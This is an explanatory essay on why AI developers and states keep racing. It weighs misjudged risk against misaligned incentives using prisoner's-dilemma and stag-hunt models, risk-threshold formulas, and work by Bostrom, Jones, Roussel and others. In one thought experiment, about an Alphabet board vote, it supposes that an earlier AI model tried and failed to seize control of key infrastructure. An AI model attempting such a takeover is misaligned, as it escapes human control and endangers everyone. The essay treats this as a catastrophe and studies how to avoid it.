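# Why AI developers and states race: misjudged risk or misaligned incentives

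## What the two diagnoses claim and how they could be told apart

An AI race is a competition in which developers or states gain from reaching more capable AI first, and caution slows them down. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the main rival states are the United States and China. Caution includes testing a system before release, funding research into how to control it, and being willing to delay or drop a project that looks too risky. These take time and money that a less careful rival can spend on getting ahead.

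Many of the people racing to build advanced AI say it could end in disaster. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 percent. All three went on building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares collect these remarks in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For comparison, they note that bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

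There are two common explanations for why AI developers and states race. According to the *ignorance diagnosis*, they race because they hold false beliefs about the danger, their rivals or the kind of game they are in. According to the *incentive diagnosis*, they understand the danger but race anyway because slowing down alone would leave them worse off. Better information should slow the race if the ignorance diagnosis is right, but if the incentive diagnosis is right, it will change little until somebody changes the rewards, for instance with a law or treaty that binds everyone.

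### What an actor can be wrong about

A developer can misjudge the danger itself. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that even specialists struggle to measure how safe a neural network is, so an overconfident company may take too few precautions without knowingly taking a risk.

A developer or state may misjudge its rival, thinking that the rival does not care about the danger or will race whatever happens, when the rival would gladly stop if others did too. Askell and colleagues want to correct misconceptions such as the belief that the parties' interests conflict more than they do.

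The incentives diagnosis can also be wrong about the game, by assuming that being first is desirable. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that the cities are racing is no evidence that racing is in any city's interest, even its selfish interest.

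Then there is a possibility that neither diagnosis covers. An actor might understand the risk and think it worth taking by its own values, which makes its choice a case of *informed acceptance*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the clearest argument for it. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in virtually every field) to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. In his simplest model people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching now carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

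(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent.

That sum counts only the lifespans of people now alive, so it gives future generations no weight. In the discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. His more elaborate models, in which safety research lowers the risk over time, often recommend waiting, typically for less than ten years. So someone can accept the risk of building superintelligence and still object to the present speed. Others accept the risk on different grounds. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. No new fact about the danger would change the mind of someone who thinks that way.

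### Two games that look alike

The claim that a company "cannot afford to slow down alone" is about an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because a friend who switched shops would end up alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and the textbook AI Safety Book uses this to explain why a race might continue even if all parties agree that it risks catastrophe.

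The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. The numbers in the table below are made up, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races either way. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back.

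Now suppose both developers come to believe that a lone winner might well lose control of its own system, so the value of racing against a restrained rival drops from 4 to 2. For simplicity, the other numbers stay the same.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *stag hunt*, or trust dilemma. Each side does best by racing if the other races and restraining itself if the other does, so there are two equilibria and the outcome depends on trust. The name comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) applies the parable to global AI competition.

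How much trust does it take? Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back is rational for A if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is A's payoff when both hold back, b when A holds back alone, c when A races alone and d when both race. With the stag hunt numbers this comes to 3p > 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back once it is more than 50 percent confident in B. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers it comes to 3p > 3p + 1, which no value of p can satisfy. Trust is useless there, and only different payoffs will help.

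The payoffs in that formula are the ones the players expect, given their beliefs. An outsider can therefore shift them by changing the real consequences of the players' choices, for example with a fine for reckless releases, or by correcting a mistaken belief. Only the players' beliefs changed between the first table and the second. Correcting a belief about danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma* derives the level of risk at which that happens.

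People often confuse the two games. In July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees asked the US government for help building tools to pace development. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, called their situation the classic prisoner's dilemma, in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both parts of that description fit the stag hunt table just as well. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that its rival had stopped.

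It is hard for either side to be sure that the other will not race. Suppose A and B have each privately concluded that racing is worthwhile only if the other races. A does not know that B thinks this, so A expects B to race, and races. Even if A learns what B thinks, A may still worry that B does not know what A thinks. In that case B will race out of fear, and A had better race too. The same worry can repeat at every further level of what each knows about the other. *Common knowledge* removes it, because everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is one reason people make public statements that contain no new facts. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose preamble is reproduced in *The perpetual technological cage*, is explicitly intended to create common knowledge of how many experts oppose a rush to build superintelligence.

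Even when the danger is common knowledge, A knows only that B has a reason to hold back. A also wants *assurance*, meaning good reason to believe that B is holding back, which inspections of data centres could provide. Warnings between competitors are a poor substitute. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* starts from the problem that a rival may suspect that the evidence overstates the risk.

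### Four questions

Suppose an actor that is racing now underestimates the danger. It might slow down if it alone learned the truth, if every actor learned it, if everyone also knew that everyone had learned it, or only under an enforceable agreement. The first of these conditions that would be enough to slow it down shows what was keeping it in the race.

| The actor slows down… | What was keeping it in the race |
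|---|---|
| once it alone learns the truth | Its own ignorance of the danger or of the game |
| once every actor learns it | Its rivals' ignorance of the danger |
| once everyone knows that everyone has learned it | Ignorance about the rival, in a stag hunt |
| only under an enforceable agreement | Incentives |
| not even then | Informed acceptance |

If all the actors in the second row learn the truth privately, none knows that the others have, so each is in the same position as if it had learned alone. Its choice can differ only because it sees the others behaving differently. A yes here therefore describes a follower, an actor that would not stop first but stops when it notices that a newly frightened rival has eased off.

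The fourth row also covers two different cases, because an agreement can both let each side see what the other is doing and punish cheating. An actor that wants inspections but has no wish to cheat is still in a stag hunt and lacks assurance that its rival will comply. If it would cheat whenever it could get away with it, even when certain that its rival was complying, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the pure form of the incentive diagnosis.

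Roussel and colleagues reach a similar test through a mathematical model of two states. The model has two thresholds of feared loss. Above the lower one, a state pauses if its rival also pauses, and above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races on. A state between the two needs to trust that its rival will pause, and a state below both will race unless something changes its payoffs. The thresholds apply to the loss a state perceives, which may differ from the real loss.

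An answer is of little use unless "slow down" is defined. A company might refuse a permanent ban under any circumstances but readily accept a two-year delay for safety testing if its competitors had to accept it too. This company looks like a case of informed acceptance when asked about the ban, but looks constrained by its incentives when asked about the delay.

### Who holds which diagnosis

The ignorance diagnosis is clearest in a thought experiment about Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company. In it, DeepMind's staff are preparing a training run that they expect to be the last before AI matches people in every area. An earlier model has already tried and failed to take control of key infrastructure. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, presents all this to Alphabet's board and convinces every director that the next system will almost certainly destroy humanity. The directors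 would surely not go ahead, whatever OpenAI or China was doing, because they would be voting for their own deaths. If that is right, Alphabet is racing today because its directors do not believe the danger is that great.

I think most readers will grant the vote.

The story reaches its conclusion by assuming near-certainty, but no board is likely to have evidence that clear before it has to decide. If a rival will build the system anyway, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and Alphabet's participation raises the total to 22 percent, then stopping removes two percentage points of risk. Alphabet would also give up whatever winning is worth and leave the outcome to a competitor it may trust less than itself. A board that understood these numbers could still vote to continue.

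Yudkowsky and Soares also hold the ignorance diagnosis, especially about states. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* they say the main impediment to stopping is that world leaders don't realize the danger, and in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* they argue that a country that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead. They want monitoring and enforcement, by military force if necessary, for countries that have failed to understand. Under the incentive diagnosis, countries that do understand would need watching too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state that saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try. Their answer to the first of the four questions therefore depends on the danger being close to certain, and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent is far below that.

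Yudkowsky and Soares give a more psychological explanation for the companies. They allow that game-theoretic explanations may hold "a grain of truth", and they quote Elon Musk saying that AI was coming with or without him and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. But they put more weight on a culture that has grown used to extreme risk, on founders' optimism, and on people saying that AI may end the world without really expecting it to. The claim that people don't really expect it may well be true of some of them, but it makes the ignorance diagnosis too easy to defend, because anyone who states a high risk and keeps building can be said not to truly believe it.

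The incentive diagnosis has the same weakness, since any company can say that its rivals leave it no choice. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that a company that thinks it is forced to charge ahead should be begging world leaders to end the race. If the incentive diagnosis is right, then, companies should lobby for limits that bind everyone, themselves included. A company that opposes such limits either doubts the danger, accepts it, or does not believe the limits would work.

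The incentive diagnosis treats responsible AI development as a *collective action problem*: all developers would gain if all held back, but each has reason not to hold back alone. Askell and colleagues, who make this argument, believe that many AI companies would prefer to run lower risks than competition allows. Drug companies also profit from speed, but in this account they have most plausibly avoided a race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure make them pay for failures. In the more recent model of *The AGI race and existential risk*, firms race once the market is large enough, even though reaching their goal has negative expected value for them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

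Yet Askell and colleagues do not rule ignorance out. They note that some collective action problems exist only because somebody is mistaken about the payoffs, and that correcting the mistake solves those. They also describe how one company's ignorance changes another's incentives. A developer that underrates the risk is less likely to hold back, so a cautious competitor has less reason to expect restraint in return and more to fear from being overtaken. The ignorance diagnosis then fits the careless company and the incentive diagnosis fits the careful one, even though both are racing because the careless company underrates the risk.

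Some writers take a position between the two diagnoses and argue that the players are wrong about which game they are in. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that rational states that put survival first face a trust dilemma over superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing and disputes it. If they are right, governments that race because they believe it is the dominant strategy are mistaken, but they would still need assurance about each other after correcting that mistake.

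### Whether wisdom is what is missing

Some people think humanity has enough capability but too little wisdom. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, Chris Leong suggests that AI companies may be making a grave mistake by aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself in a runaway loop. Leong's alternative is a "wisdom explosion", in which people and AI systems together keep improving their judgment. Among other things, Leong hopes that reckless actors who got hold of these AI systems would realize they were being foolish.

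That particular hope depends on the ignorance diagnosis. An actor that would stop racing if it learned the truth would benefit greatly from a wise adviser. In a stag hunt, the advice works only if each side can tell that the other has heard it and is acting on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, an honest adviser to a company that cared only about its own payoff would have to tell it to keep racing and to press for a rule that also binds its rivals. Leong's notion of wisdom includes coordinating well, so the proposal could still work if the incentive diagnosis is right, but the wisdom would then have to be used to design agreements that rivals can check and enforce.

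## Models in which perceived risk decides whether restraint is possible

Whether two rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend solely on the probability that the winner of the race loses control of the AI it has built. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, calculates how high that probability must be before restraint becomes possible.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma ends

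The model has two players, which could be companies or states. Each either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If either builds, the first superintelligence determines the outcome, because the post assumes it can stop or defeat any later one. With probability q, its makers lose control of it and both players get D, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. When both build, each is equally likely to win, so W and −W cancel out and each player's expected payoff is qD.

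Writing |D| for the size of the loss from doom, player A can expect:

- 0 if both pause
- (1 − q)W − q|D| if A builds alone
- −q|D| if both build
- −(1 − q)W − q|D| if A pauses while B builds

Suppose B builds. A does better by building too, because the danger is q either way and building gives A an even chance of winning. Now suppose B pauses. A gains by building alone only if (1 − q)W is greater than q|D|, which means only if q is below

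q* = W / (W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q* and a stag hunt above it. The table gives A's payoffs on either side of the threshold when W is 1 and |D| is 9, which makes q* 10 percent.

| What happens | A's payoff at 5% risk | A's payoff at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| A builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| A pauses alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

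The threshold q* falls as doom gets worse relative to victory. If doom is 99 times as bad as victory is good, q* is 1 percent. The post calls that ratio plausible and treats a ratio of 9 as conservative, since doom means losing all control of the future and probably extinction.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that a ban on superintelligence could not work the way nuclear deterrence does. He reasoned that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas safety advocates believe that building a superintelligence amounts to firing it. A country that abstained would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought a ban made sense only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In the model, a threshold of 50 percent is right only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as victory is good.

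The threshold q* does not depend on how much A fears losing, because A cannot lose to a rival that has paused. That fear does affect how sure A needs to be that B has paused.

### How much trust a pause needs

Let p again be A's confidence that B will hold back. Building helps A in the contest whatever B does: it turns a standoff into a win if B pauses, and a defeat into an even match if B builds. Either way the improvement is worth (1 − q)W. The cost of building is q|D|, but A adds this danger only if B would have paused, because otherwise the danger exists anyway. Pausing is therefore A's best choice if p × q|D| is greater than (1 − q)W, or

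p > (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

With |D| at nine times W, this gives the following.

| Risk of doom (q) | How sure A must be that B will pause |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level of confidence is enough |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

A player that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts p at 50 percent, should pause once the risk exceeds about 18 percent.

So learning that the danger is greater first makes restraint possible, and then lowers the trust that restraint requires. But a mutual race remains an equilibrium at any risk short of certainty. If both players know the chance of doom is 50 percent, each expects a payoff of −4.5 when both build. If A stops alone, it expects −5, because the danger is the same and it has given up its chance of winning. Each player therefore does better by racing if it expects the other to race, even though both understand the risk.

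This result depends on the assumption that one builder is as dangerous as two. Suppose instead that competition leads to haste, making a mutual race riskier than a lone project. With the same payoffs and a 20 percent risk from a lone builder, A should stop even if B continues, once a mutual race would raise the risk above about 29 percent. The two percentage points that Alphabet added in the earlier example are far too few to make A stop.

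The post argues that the heads of the leading companies already see enough risk to make the race a stag hunt. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe loosely fits that claim. With a ratio of 9, he would need to be certain that a rival was pausing before he paused if he put the risk at 10 percent, but only 33 percent confident if he put it at 25 percent. However, his estimate covers catastrophes of every kind, while q is only the chance that the winner loses control. The ratio of 9 is also an unmeasured judgment about how bad doom is.

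### Four worlds

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state can have good reason to pause alone. A state that pauses can still win, though more slowly, and its superintelligence is safe if it does. Racing is faster but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, a figure based on surveys of experts. A pause in this model is therefore closer to careful development than to a permanent ban.

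What the two states do depends on four variables. The first is the capability gap between the leading state (the frontrunner) and the other (the laggard). The second is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner if the outcome is safe, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The third, C, is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely, so C = 5 means that catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good. The fourth, σ, is technological uncertainty.

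Depending on these, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

The formulas in the paper's appendix give numerical values for the borders. If two states are exactly level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, the states are in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, in Trust (the stag hunt) when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when C is above about 8.9.

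When one state has a lead, the two states pause at different values of C. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time if both states behaved alike. It will pause once C passes about 1.4, whatever the laggard does, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard will not pause until C reaches about 3.6, even if the frontrunner has paused. Values of C between these two thresholds produce Subversion, in which only the frontrunner pauses. If both states came to believe at the same moment that C was 2, the frontrunner would stop and the laggard would use the time to catch up, even though they agreed about the danger.

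Roussel and colleagues also find that pausing becomes easier when the winner's advantage shrinks or when uncertainty grows. With σ at 0.2 instead of 0.1, two evenly matched states need a C of only 0.8 for Trust and 2.2 for Safe Harmony. In the model, a higher σ means that luck matters more and cutting corners gains less of a lead, so states have less reason to do it. Roussel and colleagues read σ more broadly, as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but the equations support only the narrower reading because somebody always wins in this model.

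Both states face the same C in the model, and the paper leaves differing beliefs about C to future work. It argues that the perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing warnings by researchers, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are evidence that C is rising, but they don't show whether a government's C is above 1.6.

### When the prize grows with the danger

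The models so far hold the value of winning fixed while the players learn about the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to this assumption in 2024, in a passage quoted in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*. He argued that a government that understands advanced AI well enough to fear it will also understand that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a lag of a few months could become permanent. He therefore expected any arms control agreement to be extremely unstable, at least early on. James Miller's 2012 book *Singularity Rising*, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, had already described nations that develop AI as fast as they can because they know the stakes, even though they understand that haste could destroy the world.

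In the threshold formula, raising W tenfold, from 1 to 10, while |D| stays at 9 raises q* from 10 percent to 53 percent. A much smaller increase can undo the effect of a warning. If W is 1 and a player who believed the risk was 5 percent learns that it is 20 percent, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. But if the same briefing also leads the player to believe that the prize is more than 2.25 times as large as it had thought, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. The model of Roussel and colleagues is just as sensitive to the perceived prize, because it measures C against the prize. Two level states with a C of 5 are in Trust, but if they decide that winning is worth ten times more, their C falls to 0.5 and they are in Preemption.

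Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the conditions that would make winning the race so valuable would also make the race more dangerous. The usual case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. That would require AI to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which is also when researchers would have the least time to work out how to control it. A system that could overwhelm every army would also be an extreme threat to its own makers if they lost control of it.

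Racing also risks war. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power that saw its rival getting close to building it would have reason to attack the rival's data centres first. A power that was unaware of the threat would not attack, but it would not be racing either. Secrecy might prevent an attack, although a project of that size is hard to hide. A power that expected to win the race might not attack, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

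These arguments show that a larger prize brings more danger, but not that the danger grows fast enough to restore the stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. After a tenfold rise in W, restoring the stag hunt would require the risk to pass 53 percent or |D| to grow tenfold too. If D already stands for extinction, |D| can't grow much.

Katzke and Futerman arrive at a stag hunt more easily because the states in their model put survival first. These states race only to escape a rival's domination and see no great value in dominating others. If its rival has paused, such a state gains nothing by building alone, so even a small risk is reason enough not to. How widely Katzke and Futerman's conclusion applies depends on how many governments want only to avoid losing. They themselves report that Amodei has called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust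 military superiority", which sounds more like trying to win.

Even states that care only about survival may need a lot of reassurance before they hold back. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. Katzke and Futerman say that even far from perfect verification could make cooperation possible, because a race is so much worse for both sides than restraint. In their example, though, the United States would need rather good verification to be that sure.

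The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control mostly fails because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect. Inspectors could tell its huge data centres apart from most civilian AI work, and no army would yet depend on the system, so they could check for it without learning much else. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

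*Against racing to AGI* disputes the size of the prize. The paper accepts for the sake of argument that very advanced AI would dominate much weaker AI, but doubts that being one step ahead is enough. A state might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. Leads that large are hard to keep when rivals can steal a model, train their own systems on its answers, or sabotage the data centres it runs in. Explosive AI progress might create such a lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

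The paper turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by changing the payoffs in steps. The payoffs start at 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for a mutual race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. After a long discussion of catastrophic risks, the payoff for a mutual race falls from 2 to 1, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about the prize then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. Finally, the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, and the game becomes a stag hunt. The paper warns that only the order of these numbers is meaningful, but the order is enough to show that, in its tables, the danger alone leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma.

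In the LessWrong post, the danger alone is enough to remove a developer's temptation to build when its rival has stopped. The tables in *Against racing to AGI* include the risk only when both sides race, while the post also includes it when one side builds alone. If AI is dangerous mainly because competitors hurry, a developer whose rival has stopped can take its time, so knowing about the danger will not remove the temptation to build. If superintelligence is dangerous even when its builder takes its time, the temptation disappears once the builder understands this. Racers therefore need to know where the danger comes from as well as how high it is.

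*Against racing to AGI* takes no position on whether a state should race against an opponent that is certain to race regardless. It argues that no opponent is certain to do so, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The formulas for p omit this effect because they treat A's confidence in B as given. If A builds because it doubts B, it gives B a reason to build, and A's doubts turn out to be justified.

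### Accepting the risk knowingly

W and D are valuations, so two actors can agree about q and still have different incentives. Suppose everyone accepts that the risk is 20 percent. An actor who thinks doom is 99 times as bad as victory is good wants to pause if its rival does. An actor who thinks doom is only twice as bad would build at any risk below 33 percent, even if it were certain that its rival had paused. If these two face each other, the bolder one builds, and the cautious one builds because it expects this. One bold player is enough to keep both racing, and more evidence for the 20 percent figure would not change that.

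That bold player would still welcome an agreement that bound them both. It gets −q|D| from a mutual race and 0 from a mutual pause. In fact nobody in the post's basic model prefers a race to such an agreement, because one player's victory is exactly as bad for the other and superintelligence creates nothing of value for both. Informed acceptance only becomes possible when that changes. Let the loser's loss be L, smaller than W. Each player then prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause if

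q < (W − L) / (W − L + 2|D|).

With W at 10, L at 1 and |D| at 9, this means any risk below 33 percent. The post calls this game a Deadlock. A treaty cannot get the players out of it because neither wants one.

Whether anyone is in that position depends on how much good superintelligence would do. In Bostrom's model, it would lengthen everyone's life, including the lives of people in the country that loses. His 97 percent limit on acceptable risk assumes lives of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left on average, and life got no better in other ways, the limit would be 33 percent. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so out of self-interest they should accept more risk than the young and comfortable.

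Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. In the simplest version, the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The wait that gives people alive today the most years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if this comes out negative. For example, if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a fifth of what remains each year, people should wait a little over three years and then launch at a risk of about 10 percent. If safety research is very slow, waiting buys little, and if it is very fast, the job is soon done. The longest waits come in between.

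In a more detailed version, he assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A close race makes such a pause hard, since a developer can pause alone only for as long as its lead lasts. He suggests that if the United States and China were nearly level, they might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their largest AI centres were idle. So even someone who accepts his whole argument would gain from coordinating with rivals on a short pause near the end of development, though not on a ban.

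Giving weight to future generations, which Bostrom does not do here, would make |D| much larger. Concern for people who already exist, whose lives Bostrom does count, can also be a reason to disagree with him. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that the race threatens his own chances of living to 65, and he calls Bostrom's support for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

Wealth is a much weaker reason than longevity for taking the gamble. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Society should keep it running as long as

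yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For the average American today it is about 6. As people get richer, an extra dollar means less to them and an extra year of life is worth more dollars, so at some point they should switch the AI off.

When that point comes depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number, γ. At γ = 1 it loses value slowly, and with a yearly risk of 1 percent people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2 they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start, whether γ is 1 or 2. Jones says that these yearly risks are made up, so the results are no guide to what anyone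 should do. But they show that two people with the same beliefs about AI can rationally differ over whether to accept a 4 percent or a 33 percent risk of extinction. The case for caution is weaker if AI cuts death rates, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

Better safety techniques could make matters worse when actors tolerate different levels of risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. If such an actor is waiting only because the risk is slightly too high for it, a new safety technique may lead it to launch at a risk that everyone else would still find intolerable.

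Some people accept the danger of AI because they think a rival's victory would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which describes Chinese dominance in AI as the technology's single greatest risk. Fear of defeat raises L but doesn't change q*, so this usually isn't informed acceptance. Suppose the risk is 20 percent, W is 1, and defeat is as bad as doom, at 9. The game is still a stag hunt, but a player now has to be 80 percent sure that its rival is pausing, up from 44 percent. Someone who races only to stop China is asking for assurance and should be willing to stop if China verifiably does; carrying on anyway would mean they want to win.

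How bad defeat is compared with extinction depends on one's values. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling the fear that the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Katzke and Futerman question whether victory would even prevent tyranny. The company or officials controlling an American superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, and the public would have little chance to limit their power if the project were built quickly and in secret. Anyone who races to prevent a foreign dictatorship has to weigh that goal against the chance of creating a dictatorship in their own country.

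## Models in which fully informed rivals still race

Economists have built several models in which every developer knows the exact probability of disaster, and in most of them developers race anyway. These models are the best theoretical support for the view that misaligned incentives cause racing, because the developers in them already know the risk. The models differ considerably in how much danger it takes to stop a race, and much of the difference depends on whether a developer can see and respond to a rival slowing down.

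### Staying in a race that everyone regrets

*The AGI race and existential risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Each firm splits limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms divide the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

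There is also a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they race regardless. In a made-up example, the winner gets 10 if its AGI is safe, the losers get nothing, and everyone loses 10 if there is a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 60 percent whoever wins, then winning is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. A firm with no rivals would leave AGI alone, because doing nothing is worth 0. But a firm whose rivals are going ahead would suffer the catastrophe even if it dropped out. Its expected payoff if a rival wins is −6, which is worse than −2, so it tries to win. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

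With the same numbers, a firm might slow its rivals by committing itself to caution. Suppose one firm convincingly promises to take enough care to cut its own risk of doom to 20 percent. For its rival, losing the race now means a loss of only 2, no worse than winning with a 60 percent risk. The rival no longer gains by rushing, so it has reason to spend more on safety too. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues find that such a commitment can leave all the firms better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may also support regulation out of self-interest.

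Giving firms more resources always brings AGI closer. With few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the resources into safety, but above the critical market size it increases the risk of doom. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity further without knowing the level at which it would kill them all. In this model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

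Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when rivals deploy. Let V be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the cost of ruin to each player and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, a player can expect:

- πV − (1 − π)D − I if it deploys first
- −(1 − π)D if its rival deploys first

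The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. With I at 1 and π at 50 percent, a player deploys as soon as V passes 2. But if D is 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 102. Tan calls the range between 2 and 102 the "suicide region", which grows as D increases.

D cancels because Tan compares deploying with watching a rival deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If a player could choose a world in which both held off, D would not cancel. Tan defends the comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration for granted. That amounts to setting p, the confidence that a rival will hold back, to zero in the stag hunt formula, and at zero no amount of danger can justify restraint. Tan therefore assumes complete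 distrust and works out what follows from it.

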